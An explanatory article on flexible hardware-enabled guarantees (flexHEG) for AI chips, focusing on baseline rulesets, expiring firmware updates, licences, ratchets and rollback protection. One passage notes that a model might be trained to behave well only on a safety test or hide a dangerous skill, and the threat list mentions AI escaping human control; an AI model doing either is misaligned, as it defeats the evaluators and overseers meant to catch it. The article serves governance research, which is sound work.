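# Baseline rulesets in hardware-enforced governance of AI compute

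## What are hardware-enforced rules for AI chips?

Hardware-enforced rules for AI chips are limits on computation that a security device, built into the chip or attached to it, applies while the chip runs. A government that wants nobody to train a very large AI model without a safety test can pass a law and punish whoever breaks it. If the chips enforced the same rule, they would stop running the training. The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, conceived by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it in the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British public research funder. The proposal includes a baseline ruleset, which is a simple, fixed set of computations that a chip would still permit after its current rules or licence expired.

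The proposal starts from chips because advanced AI needs so many of them. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the trained model. The work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and no single chip can do enough of them in a reasonable time. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second report of the series, give two examples from 2024. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the slower-networked H800s over 56 days. The chips in such a run constantly exchange intermediate results, so they sit close together in a cluster. Nvidia designs most of these chips,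 and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them. All this makes large-scale AI computation easier to find and count than most things a government might want to regulate. Small-scale computation is harder to track, and Petrie and colleagues concede that determined actors will always find some chips outside any such scheme.

Petrie and colleagues describe several dangers that could lead states to want limits on AI, all of them speculative to some degree: terrorists who use AI to build weapons, AI systems that escape human control, armies that rush unreliable systems into service, and a single state that pulls so far ahead that its rivals consider attacking before it is too late. A state that holds back its own developers gains little safety if its competitors carry on, and it may also lose the race, so each state has reason to wait for proof that the others are holding back too. According to *Mechanisms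 for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, the power to impose safety rules depends on assurance that no credible effort could flout them.

Ordinary inspection could prove compliance, but an inspector who sees enough of a training run to judge it also sees commercial and military secrets, and may pass them to a rival. A neutral inspector who reported only whether the run complied would avoid this problem, but the major powers have no such body that they all trust and would struggle to create one. The flexHEG proposal would replace the inspector with a device whose design every state could examine. The device would check the computation on site and send out only the verdict.

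### The flexHEG design

Each AI chip has its own guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. A tamper-resistant casing, called the secure enclosure, surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Several AI chips could also share one enclosure and one guarantee processor.

Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the guarantee processor and favour the network interface controller, the component through which a chip exchanges data with the rest of the data centre. Third parties can make one (Amazon was already putting its own into Nvidia systems), and modern versions already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware. A guarantee processor there can block data as well as monitor it. This position also requires little trust in, or even understanding of, what happens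 inside the AI chip. The manufacturer could instead reprogram processors already on the chip. That would be quicker, but outsiders would then have to verify code running on a proprietary design.

A guarantee processor can monitor only its own chip, and one chip's share of a large training run looks like plain arithmetic. The processors therefore have to exchange messages that can be verified. Each processor signs its messages with a private cryptographic key that never leaves the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that device and was not altered on the way. A signed statement about a device's identity, software or configuration is called an attestation.

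To form a cluster, the operator first declares which devices will send data to which. Every guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its permitted partners, generates a random session key, encrypts that key separately for each partner and sends it. It then encrypts its outgoing data with the session key, so devices not on the list cannot read it. This setup also gives the processors the cluster's layout, which many rules depend on. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the encryption uses roughly 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network and about 3% for the faster direct links between chips. They also warn that because each sender uses one session key for all its partners, an attacker who breaks into a single device could read, and perhaps forge, the traffic of every device that sends to it.

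One reason for the enclosure is that an attacker with the private key could sign any false statement, and an attacker who could reach the circuits might reset a counter. One way to build the enclosure is to run a fine conducting mesh through its walls and continuously measure the mesh's electrical properties, so that a drill or probe changes the reading. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage, and a battery would keep them running if someone cut the power. If the device detects a breach, it wipes its keys. It could also destroy the AI chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into it, or by burning permanent connections into thousands of tiny circuit elements that the chip needs in their original state. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that no remote message can trigger it.

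How strong the casing must be depends on its purpose. If owners only have to prove what they did, a casing that reveals tampering is enough, because an owner who wants to look honest will not risk visibly breaking it. If the rules must be enforced against an owner who no longer cares about looking honest, the chip must permanently stop working before anyone can cut out the guarantee processor.

A tamper-resistant enclosure is hard to build around an AI chip. A recent Nvidia chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out without letting a probe in. Hardware also fails often. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, most of the unexpected ones due to hardware, and technicians cannot repair a machine if opening its enclosure destroys it. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now on sale, and that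 nobody outside government can say how much this would cost per device. The proposal therefore allows for physical inspection alongside the hardware.

### One rule, step by step

The approvers are the states whose signatures are needed to change the rules. Suppose they agree that no training run may exceed 10^26 FLOP unless the model has passed a safety test. They write this rule into an update for the guarantee processors, and each processor accepts the update only if it carries valid signatures from at least *k* of the *n* approvers. The set of rules in force on a chip at a given moment is its ruleset.

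The chips have to count the operations behind each result, and a single running total can count some of them twice. For example, device A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to device B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two devices have performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting with a table that has one row per device. Each device sends its table with every message, and the receiver copies the rows it lacks and keeps the larger number where both tables have an entry. The computation behind any result is then the sum of the rows. For a million devices, the table takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips already exchange.

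When the next operation would push the sum past 10^26, the guarantee processor checks for a signed test result and blocks the operation if there is none. The test could run on flexHEG devices, which would hide the model from the testers and the questions from the developer, and release only the score.

A developer who wanted to cheat might stop just short of the limit, export the half-trained weights, and bring them back later disguised as new data, so that the count restarts at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device could require either an auditor's signature for any large body of outside data or that the data be several months old. With a three-month delay, they estimate that someone stringing together runs of 10^26 FLOP would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27. A subtler way to cheat is to train many smaller networks separately and combine them afterwards. Petrie and colleagues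 expect the combined system to be weaker than a single model trained with the same total compute, but they see no straightforward way for the chips to detect this.

The safety test is the weakest part of the rule. Developers might train a model to behave well only on the test, or to hide a dangerous skill, and Petrie and colleagues call detecting such tricks a very difficult open problem. More generally, a chip can measure how much computation went into a model, but it cannot detect whether someone searching a program for security flaws intends to fix or exploit them, so a rule about purposes would need evidence from other sources.

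### Verification, common rules and operating licences

The same hardware can support quite different political arrangements. In the third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) classify these arrangements by what the device does when its owner breaks the rules.

Under verification only, the baseline ruleset does nothing, and the chips give governments no new coercive power. Owners run what they like and, when another party asks, produce signed proof that they kept to the agreed norms. They can also prove that no forbidden training run took place in a data centre, by showing that its verified workloads add up to its full capacity and that none of them belonged to such a run. An owner can always refuse to prove anything, and the other parties then draw their own conclusions and retaliate, most likely by dropping the agreement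 themselves.

An enforced ruleset blocks forbidden computation before it happens, whoever owns the chips. A state that regrets the agreement cannot leave simply by announcing it, because its chips still enforce the rules and it cannot rewrite them alone. It would have to manufacture chips without the guarantee processor, which takes time and gives the other states a chance to react. This appeals to a small state that fears a large one will change its mind.

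Aarne and Petrie lean towards the view that verification alone would be more stable than an enforced ruleset. Suppose one state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules. Under verification only, its rivals can respond as soon as they notice, because nothing restricts their chips. Under an enforced ruleset, the rivals' chips stay restricted while they look for a way to lift the rules, and if changes need every approver's signature, the cheating state can block them by withholding its own. Enforcement would be the better option if a few hours of rule-breaking could win a decisive advantage, which Aarne and Petrie did not find especially plausible in April 2025. Their argument depends on rivals detecting the violation quickly, and it is hard to say in the abstract how quickly they would.

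Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise called a binding commitment, in which an owner verifiably locks its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot undo the lock during that time. Two rivals could each do this on condition that the other does the same, and neither would have to accept rules from outside.

Under discretionary enforcement, someone decides what a chip is allowed to run. The main instrument is the operating licence, a signed and usually time-limited permission that the chip needs to run some or all computations. A licence might be required only for very large training runs and granted to developers who have passed an audit. It might instead be required for any use of the chip, which would make it a remote off-switch. The off-switch has to work by letting the licence expire, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could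 block an order to stop, but would gain nothing by blocking a renewal.

Licences can address some problems that general rules cannot. For example, if a government reports that a thousand chips have gone missing, other states may wonder whether the chips are now running in a secret facility, and a verifiable refusal to license them would partly reassure those states. Location restrictions are a similar control. The chip exchanges signals with a server at a known place and enters a restricted mode if the reply takes too long, so whoever runs the servers decides where chips may work.

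How much power a licensing scheme gives any one state depends on how many signatures it requires. If five states can sign and one signature is enough, a chip shuts down only when all five refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest this version as a protection against abuse. If the licence needs all five signatures, any one state can shut the chip down. In general, when a licence needs *k* of *n* signatures, the chip shuts down once *n* − *k* + 1 states refuse to sign. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to license a dangerous use, but it also means that fewer refusals are enough to shut down a chip with a harmless use.

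A state that fills its data centres with licensed chips gives whoever renews the licences control over part of its economy, and possibly its defence. The baseline is a response to the fear of that dependence. A common ruleset is harder to use against a single state, but a coalition with enough votes could still pass rules that suit its own members and cripple everyone else. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such a system, accepted that the governing authority must be able to prevent certain computations. He wanted owners protected from surveillance and from any secret means by which the authority could shut down their work. Those protections would not prevent a shutdown that the authority announced publicly. Dalrymple therefore also wanted updates that could permanently narrow what later updates may do, but Petrie and colleagues judged this most likely infeasible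 in early versions of the technology. A fixed minimum that every chip falls back on is a more modest protection against the same danger.

Some would not consider the off-switch a defect. Aarne and Petrie discuss a scheme that deliberately lets each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing, to give states that are falling behind bargaining power. That threat becomes weaker as a baseline protects more computation.

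### How far the technology has come

No complete flexHEG system appears to be in use as of October 2026. Some of the components are on sale. The fullest survey, by Petrie and Aarne, describes them as of April 2025, so particular products may well have changed since.

The closest commercial technology is confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts data while processing it and attests to the software it has loaded. Nvidia's version was then in early release. It covered only the chips in a single server, whereas frontier training needs many servers, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would extend the protection to work spread over several chips. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were using similar features to produce signed records of how a model was trained. Such a record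 helps with verification because it is evidence of what a machine ran, but it does not enforce rules, since the owner can still run something else with the recording turned off.

Location checks need even less, because the chip only has to prove its identity to a server at a known position. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the chip takes to answer sets an upper limit on its distance from the server. That limit is typically precise enough to identify a country. The check is only as reliable as the protection around the chip's key. Protective casings already exist for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest American security rating for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers did break an older IBM model.

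Work on flexHEGs specifically has been small in scale and funded mostly by philanthropy. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round for feasibility research, funded by Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. The unofficial database Longterm Wiki lists a 2024 grant of $500,000 to a company called Saturn Data for prototyping, but this figure is uncertain without confirmation from the fund. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which infers what a chip is doing from fine measurements of its power consumption. Longview Philanthropy expected to award between $2 million and $10 million through its undated *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which covered a broader class of devices. Another undated call, *New funding round on hardware-enabled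 mechanisms (HEMs)*, asked for designs that could be in place within one to five years and preferred firmware updates and retrofits to new chips.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a serious outside effort to build a working flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million. That effort would have to produce a casing suited to AI chips, a guarantee processor that rival states could audit, and software that automatically evaluates a whole cluster's work. Dalrymple divides the problem into six components and said in February 2025 that not all of them had complete solutions.

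Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the second half of the decade. Their estimates make that date hard to meet with purpose-built chips. They estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the changeover would end between the start of 2029 and early 2033. Retrofitted parts or firmware updates could be ready two to four years after work began if integration went smoothly. That is presumably why the funders prefer them, although they would be easier to defeat.

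## What is a baseline ruleset?

A baseline ruleset is a set of restrictions that a chip could fall back on when the regular updates or licences it depends on stop arriving. It is milder than lockdown, in which the chip refuses all computation until its owner installs a valid update. In their 2025 overview of flexHEGs, Petrie and colleagues describe the baseline ruleset as relatively restrictive, allowing only such uses as jobs on small clusters or models that authorities have approved as safe.

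Aarne and Petrie describe the baseline as a fallback and compare it to a bill of rights, because it would specify forms of computation that nobody could later prohibit. They write that the chips would allow any computation at sufficiently small scales, so no authority could use the chips to censor a small AI model everywhere.

The paper describes a baseline ruleset as both a fallback and a bill of rights, without distinguishing the two. A fallback determines what a chip does after its rules expire, whereas a bill of rights always applies, even while strict rules are in force. An engineer building the device would need to know which one the states had agreed on.

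### Fallback or guaranteed minimum

Let *B* be the set of computations the baseline allows, and *R* the set the current ruleset allows. Under a pure fallback, the chip permits *R* while the ruleset is valid and *B* after it expires. The baseline has no effect until then, so a valid ruleset can forbid computations in *B*.

A guaranteed minimum is computation that no later ruleset can forbid. The chip permits everything in *B* or *R* while *R* is valid, and it still permits everything in *B* when no ruleset is valid.

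Suppose *B* allows any computation on up to 16 networked chips and nothing larger. The approvers then issue a ruleset valid from January through March. It allows training runs of up to 10^26 FLOP on clusters of any size but bans all training on biological sequence data, even on a single chip, because the approvers are worried about biological weapons. Four jobs would fare as follows.

| Job | Allowed by | Fallback, January to March | Guaranteed minimum, January to March | Both, after expiry |
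|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a chatbot on 8 chips | *B* and *R* | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Training a protein model on 8 chips | *B* only | Blocked | Runs | Runs |
| Training a language model on 16,000 chips with 5 × 10^25 FLOP | *R* only | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| Training a language model on 16,000 chips with 10^27 FLOP | Neither | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The two promises give different results only for the protein model. The laboratory can start training it in January under a guaranteed minimum, but under a fallback it has to wait until April and then decline to install the next ruleset, which nobody can force onto its chips from outside.

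A pure fallback therefore lets owners leave the current rules, but only once the installed ruleset expires. Aarne and Petrie use three months as an example of this period, the update lifetime, though in their basic configuration each update specifies its own. If an owner installed a ruleset with a ten-year lifetime, that chip could not fall back to the baseline for ten years. Unless something limits the lifetimes, the approvers could offer owners a choice between a strict ruleset with a long lifetime and an immediate return to the baseline, and an owner who depended on large clusters would probably have to accept the ruleset.

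An earlier version of the idea lies between the two promises. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report on the project, that chips could "irrevocably accept a roll-back" to a minimal ruleset, such as one that limited only the size of clusters. This seems to mean that a chip's owner could revert at any time, even before the current ruleset expired. Each chip would then run under *R* or *B*, as its owner chose. The laboratory could switch its eight chips to the baseline in January and train its protein model immediately.

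A right to revert would be as good as a guaranteed minimum for most purposes, and it might be easier to build because the chip would never have to apply two rulesets together. It would need an exception to rollback protection, which makes a device refuse firmware older than the version it already has. Aarne and Petrie point out that without this protection, an owner could prove that it had installed the latest rules and then secretly return to the old ones. The exception would therefore have to allow the baseline but no other old version.

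A baseline is only loosely comparable to a bill of rights. It restrains only the approvers and licence issuers, so the government or company that owns the chips can still decide what its own employees and customers may run on them. A baseline also does not guarantee access to the models it permits. FlexHEG devices could encrypt a model's weights so that only certain other devices can read them. Aarne and Petrie mention that chips used for research could share advanced models only with chips that can prove they run recent firmware, so a chip on its baseline might be unable to obtain the newest model even though it is allowed to run it.

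### What each promise costs

With a guaranteed minimum, the approvers can never ban anything in *B*. If they later learned that training a protein model on eight chips was far more dangerous than they thought, they could not use the chips to stop it. They would have to persuade the owners, pass ordinary laws, or replace the hardware.

The same applies to mistakes in the code. Petrie and colleagues note that it would necessarily be difficult to force users to update a baseline, so nobody could reliably fix its bugs and loopholes later. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside of any fallback version, because a repair would need the users' cooperation. If the baseline limited clusters to 16 chips but miscounted them when traffic took an unusual route, most owners might install the correction, but an owner using the flaw to build a large cluster would have no reason to.

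A pure fallback leaves the approvers free, in principle, to ban something in *B*. But wherever *B* is looser than *R*, an owner can gain by letting *R* expire. In the example, a laboratory with only eight chips loses nothing when its ruleset expires, because the only jobs that *R* allows and *B* forbids need more than 16 chips, and it gains the right to train protein models.

Large owners hardly have to choose between the baseline and the current ruleset, because rules expire separately on each chip. An owner of 10,000 chips who wanted to do some protein work could let the ruleset lapse on eight of them and renew it on the other 9,992. From April onwards, the owner could do everything the baseline allows and almost everything the ruleset allows. The ban on small-scale protein training would then affect only owners who needed all their chips under the current ruleset, for instance to link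 40 of them into one cluster. So the weaker promise of a pure fallback mainly gives the approvers more time, because after one update lifetime many owners have nearly the same freedom as they would under a guaranteed minimum.

They could try to discourage lapsing, for example by refusing to license any of an owner's chips unless the owner proved that all of them were up to date. The chips could no longer enforce the rule by themselves, because it would require a register of who owns which chips. This approach would also weaken the fallback, since owners who relied on it would lose access to everything else.

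The approvers could instead keep *B* inside *R*, so the current rules always allow at least as much as the baseline. Owners would then gain nothing by letting their rules lapse, and the two promises would have the same effect. Petrie and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they call the baseline relatively restrictive. But under a pure fallback, the approvers could still tighten *R* later until it excludes part of *B*, and an owner who distrusts them wants protection against that.

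Some designs would use expiry deliberately. Petrie and colleagues describe one in which most chips that only run approved models would operate on the baseline without a licence, and owners would apply for a licence only to develop new models.

The level of the baseline matters as much as the type of promise. Petrie and Aarne describe a minimal baseline that partially throttles a chip's performance and that nobody can revoke. They warn that the level is hard to choose, because a baseline that allows too much leaves little for the rules to govern, and if it allows too little, owners might as well have none. A throttle also affects large and small owners very differently. If every chip ran at 10% of its normal speed, a laboratory with eight chips would keep the equivalent of less than one, while an owner of 100,000 would keep the equivalent of 10,000, nearly five times the number that DeepSeek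 used to train its V3 model.

### How the idea developed

The baseline partly solves a problem that Dalrymple wanted to solve more completely. In his original vision, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, chips would automatically enforce a transparent ruleset that many states had agreed on and could update. The devices would have no software bugs, and nobody could break into them. Chips would not have to report to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. This privacy would last only if the ruleset also restricted future rulesets, because otherwise a later update could require chips to report.

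The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* describes most other parts of this scheme, including multilateral rules, regularly renewed firmware and licences that expire, but it includes neither a baseline nor any limit on future rules. One of its two critical requirements is "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers", which a permanent limit would reduce.

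The interim report, which has almost the same title and is dated 23 August 2024, appears to be the earliest document to describe a baseline. In it, Petrie and colleagues considered chips that would stop working unless they received regular firmware updates, for instance every three months. They saw that whoever wrote the updates could use this requirement to force arbitrarily restrictive rules on users. To prevent this, they proposed requiring signatures from a quorum of parties for each update, letting every chip return to a permanently approved baseline, or both. At the time, they thought such measures could likely solve the problem.

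In his February 2025 talk, Dalrymple wanted the authority to be able to change the rules quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, to respond to an AI catastrophe. This fits with his wish for permanent limits on later updates, since an owner needs such limits more when the rules might change every ten minutes than when they change every three months. His talk came after the interim report, and the other documents do not show whether he had thought of limits on future rules before anyone proposed a baseline, though the 2025 overview treats those limits as part of his original idea.

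Dalrymple co-wrote that overview, which concluded that key parts of the vision were probably infeasible, at least for the first versions of the technology. Some of the reasons concern the vision as a whole. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and many safety properties of advanced AI are not defined precisely enough for a device to check them while someone is trying to deceive it, so authorities would need at least some information from outside the chip. Nobody could justifiably trust the devices to be flawless before they had been widely used, so inspectors would have to examine some of them, which would require a register of owners and locations. The privacy that Dalrymple wanted to make permanent would therefore be incomplete from the start. States might also see a binding international ruleset as violating their sovereignty.

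Other reasons apply specifically to rules about future rules. Someone would have to invent a formal language for writing every ruleset and use it to define exactly what counts as a backdoor or as "phoning home" (requiring a chip to report to an authority). The device would also need a permanent bottom layer of firmware to check each update against these definitions. The language would have to be general enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet, and simple enough for people to work out reliably what a ruleset can do.

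Such definitions could fail. For example, an update could block large jobs unless the owner has a signed certificate, which the authority issues only to owners who describe the job in detail. No instruction in the ruleset would send information out of the chip, but every owner of a large cluster would have to report to the authority. A ban on unfair rules has the same weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention that a coalition could throttle a type of chip used mainly by one state. The rule would not need to name the state, and they think it would be difficult to write a precise restriction that reliably caught such rules.

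Petrie and colleagues add that even if the engineering worked, those with the power to set the rules might not want to limit themselves.

Dalrymple was more optimistic about software than these reasons might suggest. He cited HACMS, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs by mathematically proving its correctness. He expected AI to make such proofs take much less work, though he acknowledged that much development remained. If he is right, a permanent layer of firmware could do exactly what its specification requires from the first day. That would address the worry about coding mistakes, but it would not help if the specification itself was wrong, for example because its definition of phoning home missed the certificate trick or because a cluster of 16 chips turned out to be dangerous.

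A baseline avoids part of this difficulty. To guarantee the minimum, the chip only has to check whether a job falls within *B* and, if so, run it regardless of the ruleset, without determining whether a new ruleset is abusive. Petrie and Aarne present an irrevocable minimal version as one way to commit to never deploying certain kinds of update. A baseline still needs a layer of firmware that no update can change and that recognises the permitted jobs correctly from the beginning. Petrie and colleagues call even the baseline technically very challenging, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could perhaps come later. By April 2025 they were more cautious about it than they had been in August 2024.

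### Ratchets and binding commitments

Aarne and Petrie think that a ratchet, which lets the rules become looser over time but never stricter, would be more practical than other kinds of rules about future rules. (The interim report uses "ratchet" for the opposite, the danger that updates will impose ever more intrusive rules.) A ratchet needs no formal language, because designers can get nearly the same effect by making updates voluntary. Owners will then install an update only if they gain more from it than they lose.

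A ratchet is in effect a guaranteed minimum that grows. The owner can keep forever whatever the current ruleset allows, so each new permission becomes part of the baseline. The approvers can relax an overly strict rule in the next update, but they cannot force anyone to accept a stricter version of a rule that is too loose. They also cannot add a new kind of control, such as an operating licence, to chips that did not have it at the start.

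For this reason a ratchet would suit a world that began with very strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major incident that convinces states that the risks of advanced AI are real but leaves them unsure how large they are. The states pause frontier research and introduce chips that block every job above a moderate number of FLOP. The first of these chips go to data centres that only run approved models. The approvers then add exceptions for particular kinds of work, including important uses outside AI, and research gradually moves onto the new chips. They admit that this may seem extreme, but point out that almost all the world's existing computing power would be free of the restrictions when the scheme began.

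Even in this scenario, the approvers would have some influence over owners who refused an update. Chips with newer firmware could withhold advanced models from chips without it, which would give owners a reason to accept a stricter version. This would work only on owners who wanted those models. An owner who had found a profitable loophole and already had the model they needed could still refuse the update.

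The owner, rather than the approvers, initiates a binding commitment by verifiably locking its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period. This mainly protects the other parties, who can rely on the rules staying in place until the period ends. Correcting a flaw in the rules may have to wait until then, but the flaw does not last for the life of the chip.

The arrangement is weakest when a commitment expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties could promise to renew their commitments well before then. If two states each made a one-year commitment and promised to renew it after nine months, each would have three months' warning if the other failed to renew.

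The first commitment raises another problem because neither state wants to lock its chips before the other does. A chip cannot easily enforce a promise that depends on what a rival does with its own chips. Petrie and colleagues propose that the parties take turns, each locking only some of its chips. If each state had 10,000 chips and locked 1,000 per turn, neither would ever have locked over 1,000 more than its rival. If one stopped halfway, the other would have risked only a tenth of its chips.

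The following table compares all of these limits.

| Limit | What it protects | What it prevents | Can anyone correct errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback baseline | Owners, against a total shutdown when their rules or licences expire | Approvers cannot reduce an expired chip to less than *B* | Approvers can ban part of *B*, but only until an owner lets the ruleset lapse. Flaws in the baseline remain unless owners accept a repair. |
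| Guaranteed minimum | Owners, against any ban on *B* at any time | Approvers cannot restrict anything in *B* | Only with the owners' cooperation |
| Rules about future rules | Whatever the original rules specify, such as freedom from reporting | Approvers cannot pass certain kinds of update, even if they later have good reason to | Approvers can correct ordinary rules, but not the permanent restrictions |
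| Ratchet | Every permission that an owner already has | Approvers cannot tighten rules or add new kinds of control | Approvers can relax a rule that is too strict, but cannot force owners to accept a repair to one that is too loose |
| Binding commitment | Other parties, against a change of mind by the owner | The owner cannot lift its own rules during the fixed period | The owner can correct them when the period ends |

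For early versions of the technology, Petrie and colleagues prefer to leave out forced updates. They think the best way to achieve the spirit of Dalrymple's vision is probably to use the chips for verification, perhaps with binding commitments. Owners would then not need a baseline. The case for a baseline depends on states wanting more than this, such as a way to get new safety rules onto chips whose owners would refuse to install them.

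## How would a chip return to its baseline when its rules expire?

An owner who dislikes a new rule can decline to install it. This does little harm if the chips only produce evidence for other parties because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, each signed statement would show which version of the rules it refers to. But if states want every chip to follow the newest rules, the old ones have to stop working. Each update therefore expires after a set time, and the chip then either locks down or loads the baseline.

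### Installing an update

Aarne and Petrie treat every change of rules as an update to the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. The manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys in the processor while assembling the device, so the processor can later check their signatures without contacting anyone. An update would then go through roughly these steps:

1. The approvers write the new rules into a firmware file, along with a version number and a lifetime, and sign it with their private keys.
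2. The owner downloads the file, or carries it by hand into a data centre that has no internet connection.
3. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. It checks each signature against this hash, ignores unknown signers and repeat signatures, and accepts the file once it has counted *k* valid ones. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, *k* is the full set of approvers.
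4. The processor compares the file's version number with the oldest version it still accepts.
5. If the file passes, the processor installs it, stops accepting older versions and begins to count down the lifetime.

Petrie and Aarne give sample code only for counting the signatures. The remaining steps follow from what the two reports say about lifetimes and old versions, but neither sets out the whole procedure in one place.

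Much of this is ordinary practice. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes a product brief in which Nvidia says its H100 authenticates firmware before starting up and has protection against old versions. Requiring several states to sign, rather than one manufacturer, is unusual.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the whole system might take signatures from a supermajority of approvers, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might take a smaller majority. An update could also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures needed for later updates. This would help if a government lost its key, but a coalition with enough signatures could also use it to remove a state from the list. The baseline therefore has to be stored outside the part of the firmware that updates can change, or the same coalition could delete it.

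Designers of other security chips have had to decide who may replace the trusted keys. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a small security chip that checks a device's firmware. Its *Ownership Transfer* describes two modes in which the chip's creator or its current owner signs the next owner's keys, and another with a single fixed owner. A flexHEG would probably need replaceable keys for its ruleset and something closer to the fixed mode for its baseline.

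### Counting down the lifetime

Aarne and Petrie would give the first firmware versions short lifetimes, perhaps one month, so that repairs reach every chip quickly. The approvers could lengthen the lifetimes as the firmware became more reliable, and shorten them again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. Short lifetimes mean more work for operators. Aarne and Petrie suggest reducing it with data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A diode could deliver licences automatically to an isolated data centre without letting any secrets out.

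The chip needs a way to measure the rules' lifetime. Aarne and Petrie assume an onboard clock, which would have to keep time even while the chip was unplugged, presumably on battery power. The alternative is to count the chip's processing cycles. Petrie's 2024 design does this, and his sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use that up in just under eight days.

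A cycle counter is simpler than a clock, but it stops when the chip stops. If an owner had a 90-day allowance and left the chip in a warehouse for a year, the chip could still run for 90 days under rules that everyone else had replaced. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk and suggest that owners could report their usage, which would expose anyone saving up time.

Aarne and Petrie do not specify whether a lifetime starts when the approvers sign an update or when the owner installs it. If it starts at installation, an owner who is three versions behind could install the next version, use it for 90 days, then install the one after that, and so stay behind everyone else permanently. A fixed calendar date would prevent this, but it would make every chip in the world expire on the same day. If talks failed, there would be no gradual shutdown that might give negotiators time to notice the damage.

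Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which the chip needs a new licence at regular intervals, and each licence specifies the oldest ruleset the chip may use. An owner who ignores an update loses the use of the chip when the current licence expires. In this version, the licence's expiry could trigger the return to the baseline.

### Why chips refuse older versions

Rollback protection stops owners from secretly returning to old rules. The chip records the number of the oldest version it will accept, and this number can only go up. The chip can store it in tiny fuses, which can be blown but never restored.

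Petrie's 2024 paper estimates that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each update used one bit, updating every 90 days would use about 20 bits in five years. Updating every ten minutes, as Dalrymple wanted for emergencies, would use 144 bits a day, so a chip that had to update that often would need a different kind of protected memory.

When chips cannot return to an earlier ruleset, owners who update late can gain an advantage. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that quietly waits until its rivals have installed a stricter ruleset. The rivals cannot go back, so for a while only the state that waited can do what the new rules forbid. The old ruleset's lifetime limits how long this advantage can last.

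The version record also fails to remove every faulty release. Suppose version 6 contains a flaw and version 7 repairs it. A chip still on version 5 can install version 6, because 6 is newer than any version it has had. As Petrie notes, its owner could then exploit the flaw indefinitely. A fixed calendar expiry would solve this problem, because version 6 would stop working on its expiry date wherever it was installed. Expiry and old-version blocking together would eventually clear a faulty ruleset from every chip.

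The baseline has to remain available however many updates the chip has received, so the chip would have to store it separately from ordinary updates and exempt it from the version check. The baseline also cannot expire, because the chip falls back on it when all its other rules have expired.

### When talks fail

Suppose a data centre has 16,000 chips. It uses 12,000 of them as a single cluster to train a large model, and the other 4,000 to run chatbots in 500 groups of eight. As in the earlier example, the baseline allows any computation on up to 16 networked chips and nothing larger. On day 0, the operator installs version 7 of the ruleset, which lasts 90 days, on every chip.

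| Day | Event | With lockdown | With a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator installs version 7 | All 16,000 chips work | All 16,000 chips work |
| 60 | The approvers negotiate over version 8 | No change | No change |
| 90 | The talks fail, and the approvers sign neither version 8 nor an extension of version 7 | Last day of normal work | Last day of normal work |
| 91 | Version 7 has expired | No chip computes anything | The chatbots keep running on 4,000 chips. The training run stops, and its 12,000 chips can work only in clusters of up to 16. |
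| 120 | The approvers agree on version 8 and sign it | The operator must install it to compute anything | The operator can install it or stay on the baseline |

Under lockdown, the guarantee processor itself has to keep running after day 90, or the operator could never install version 8.

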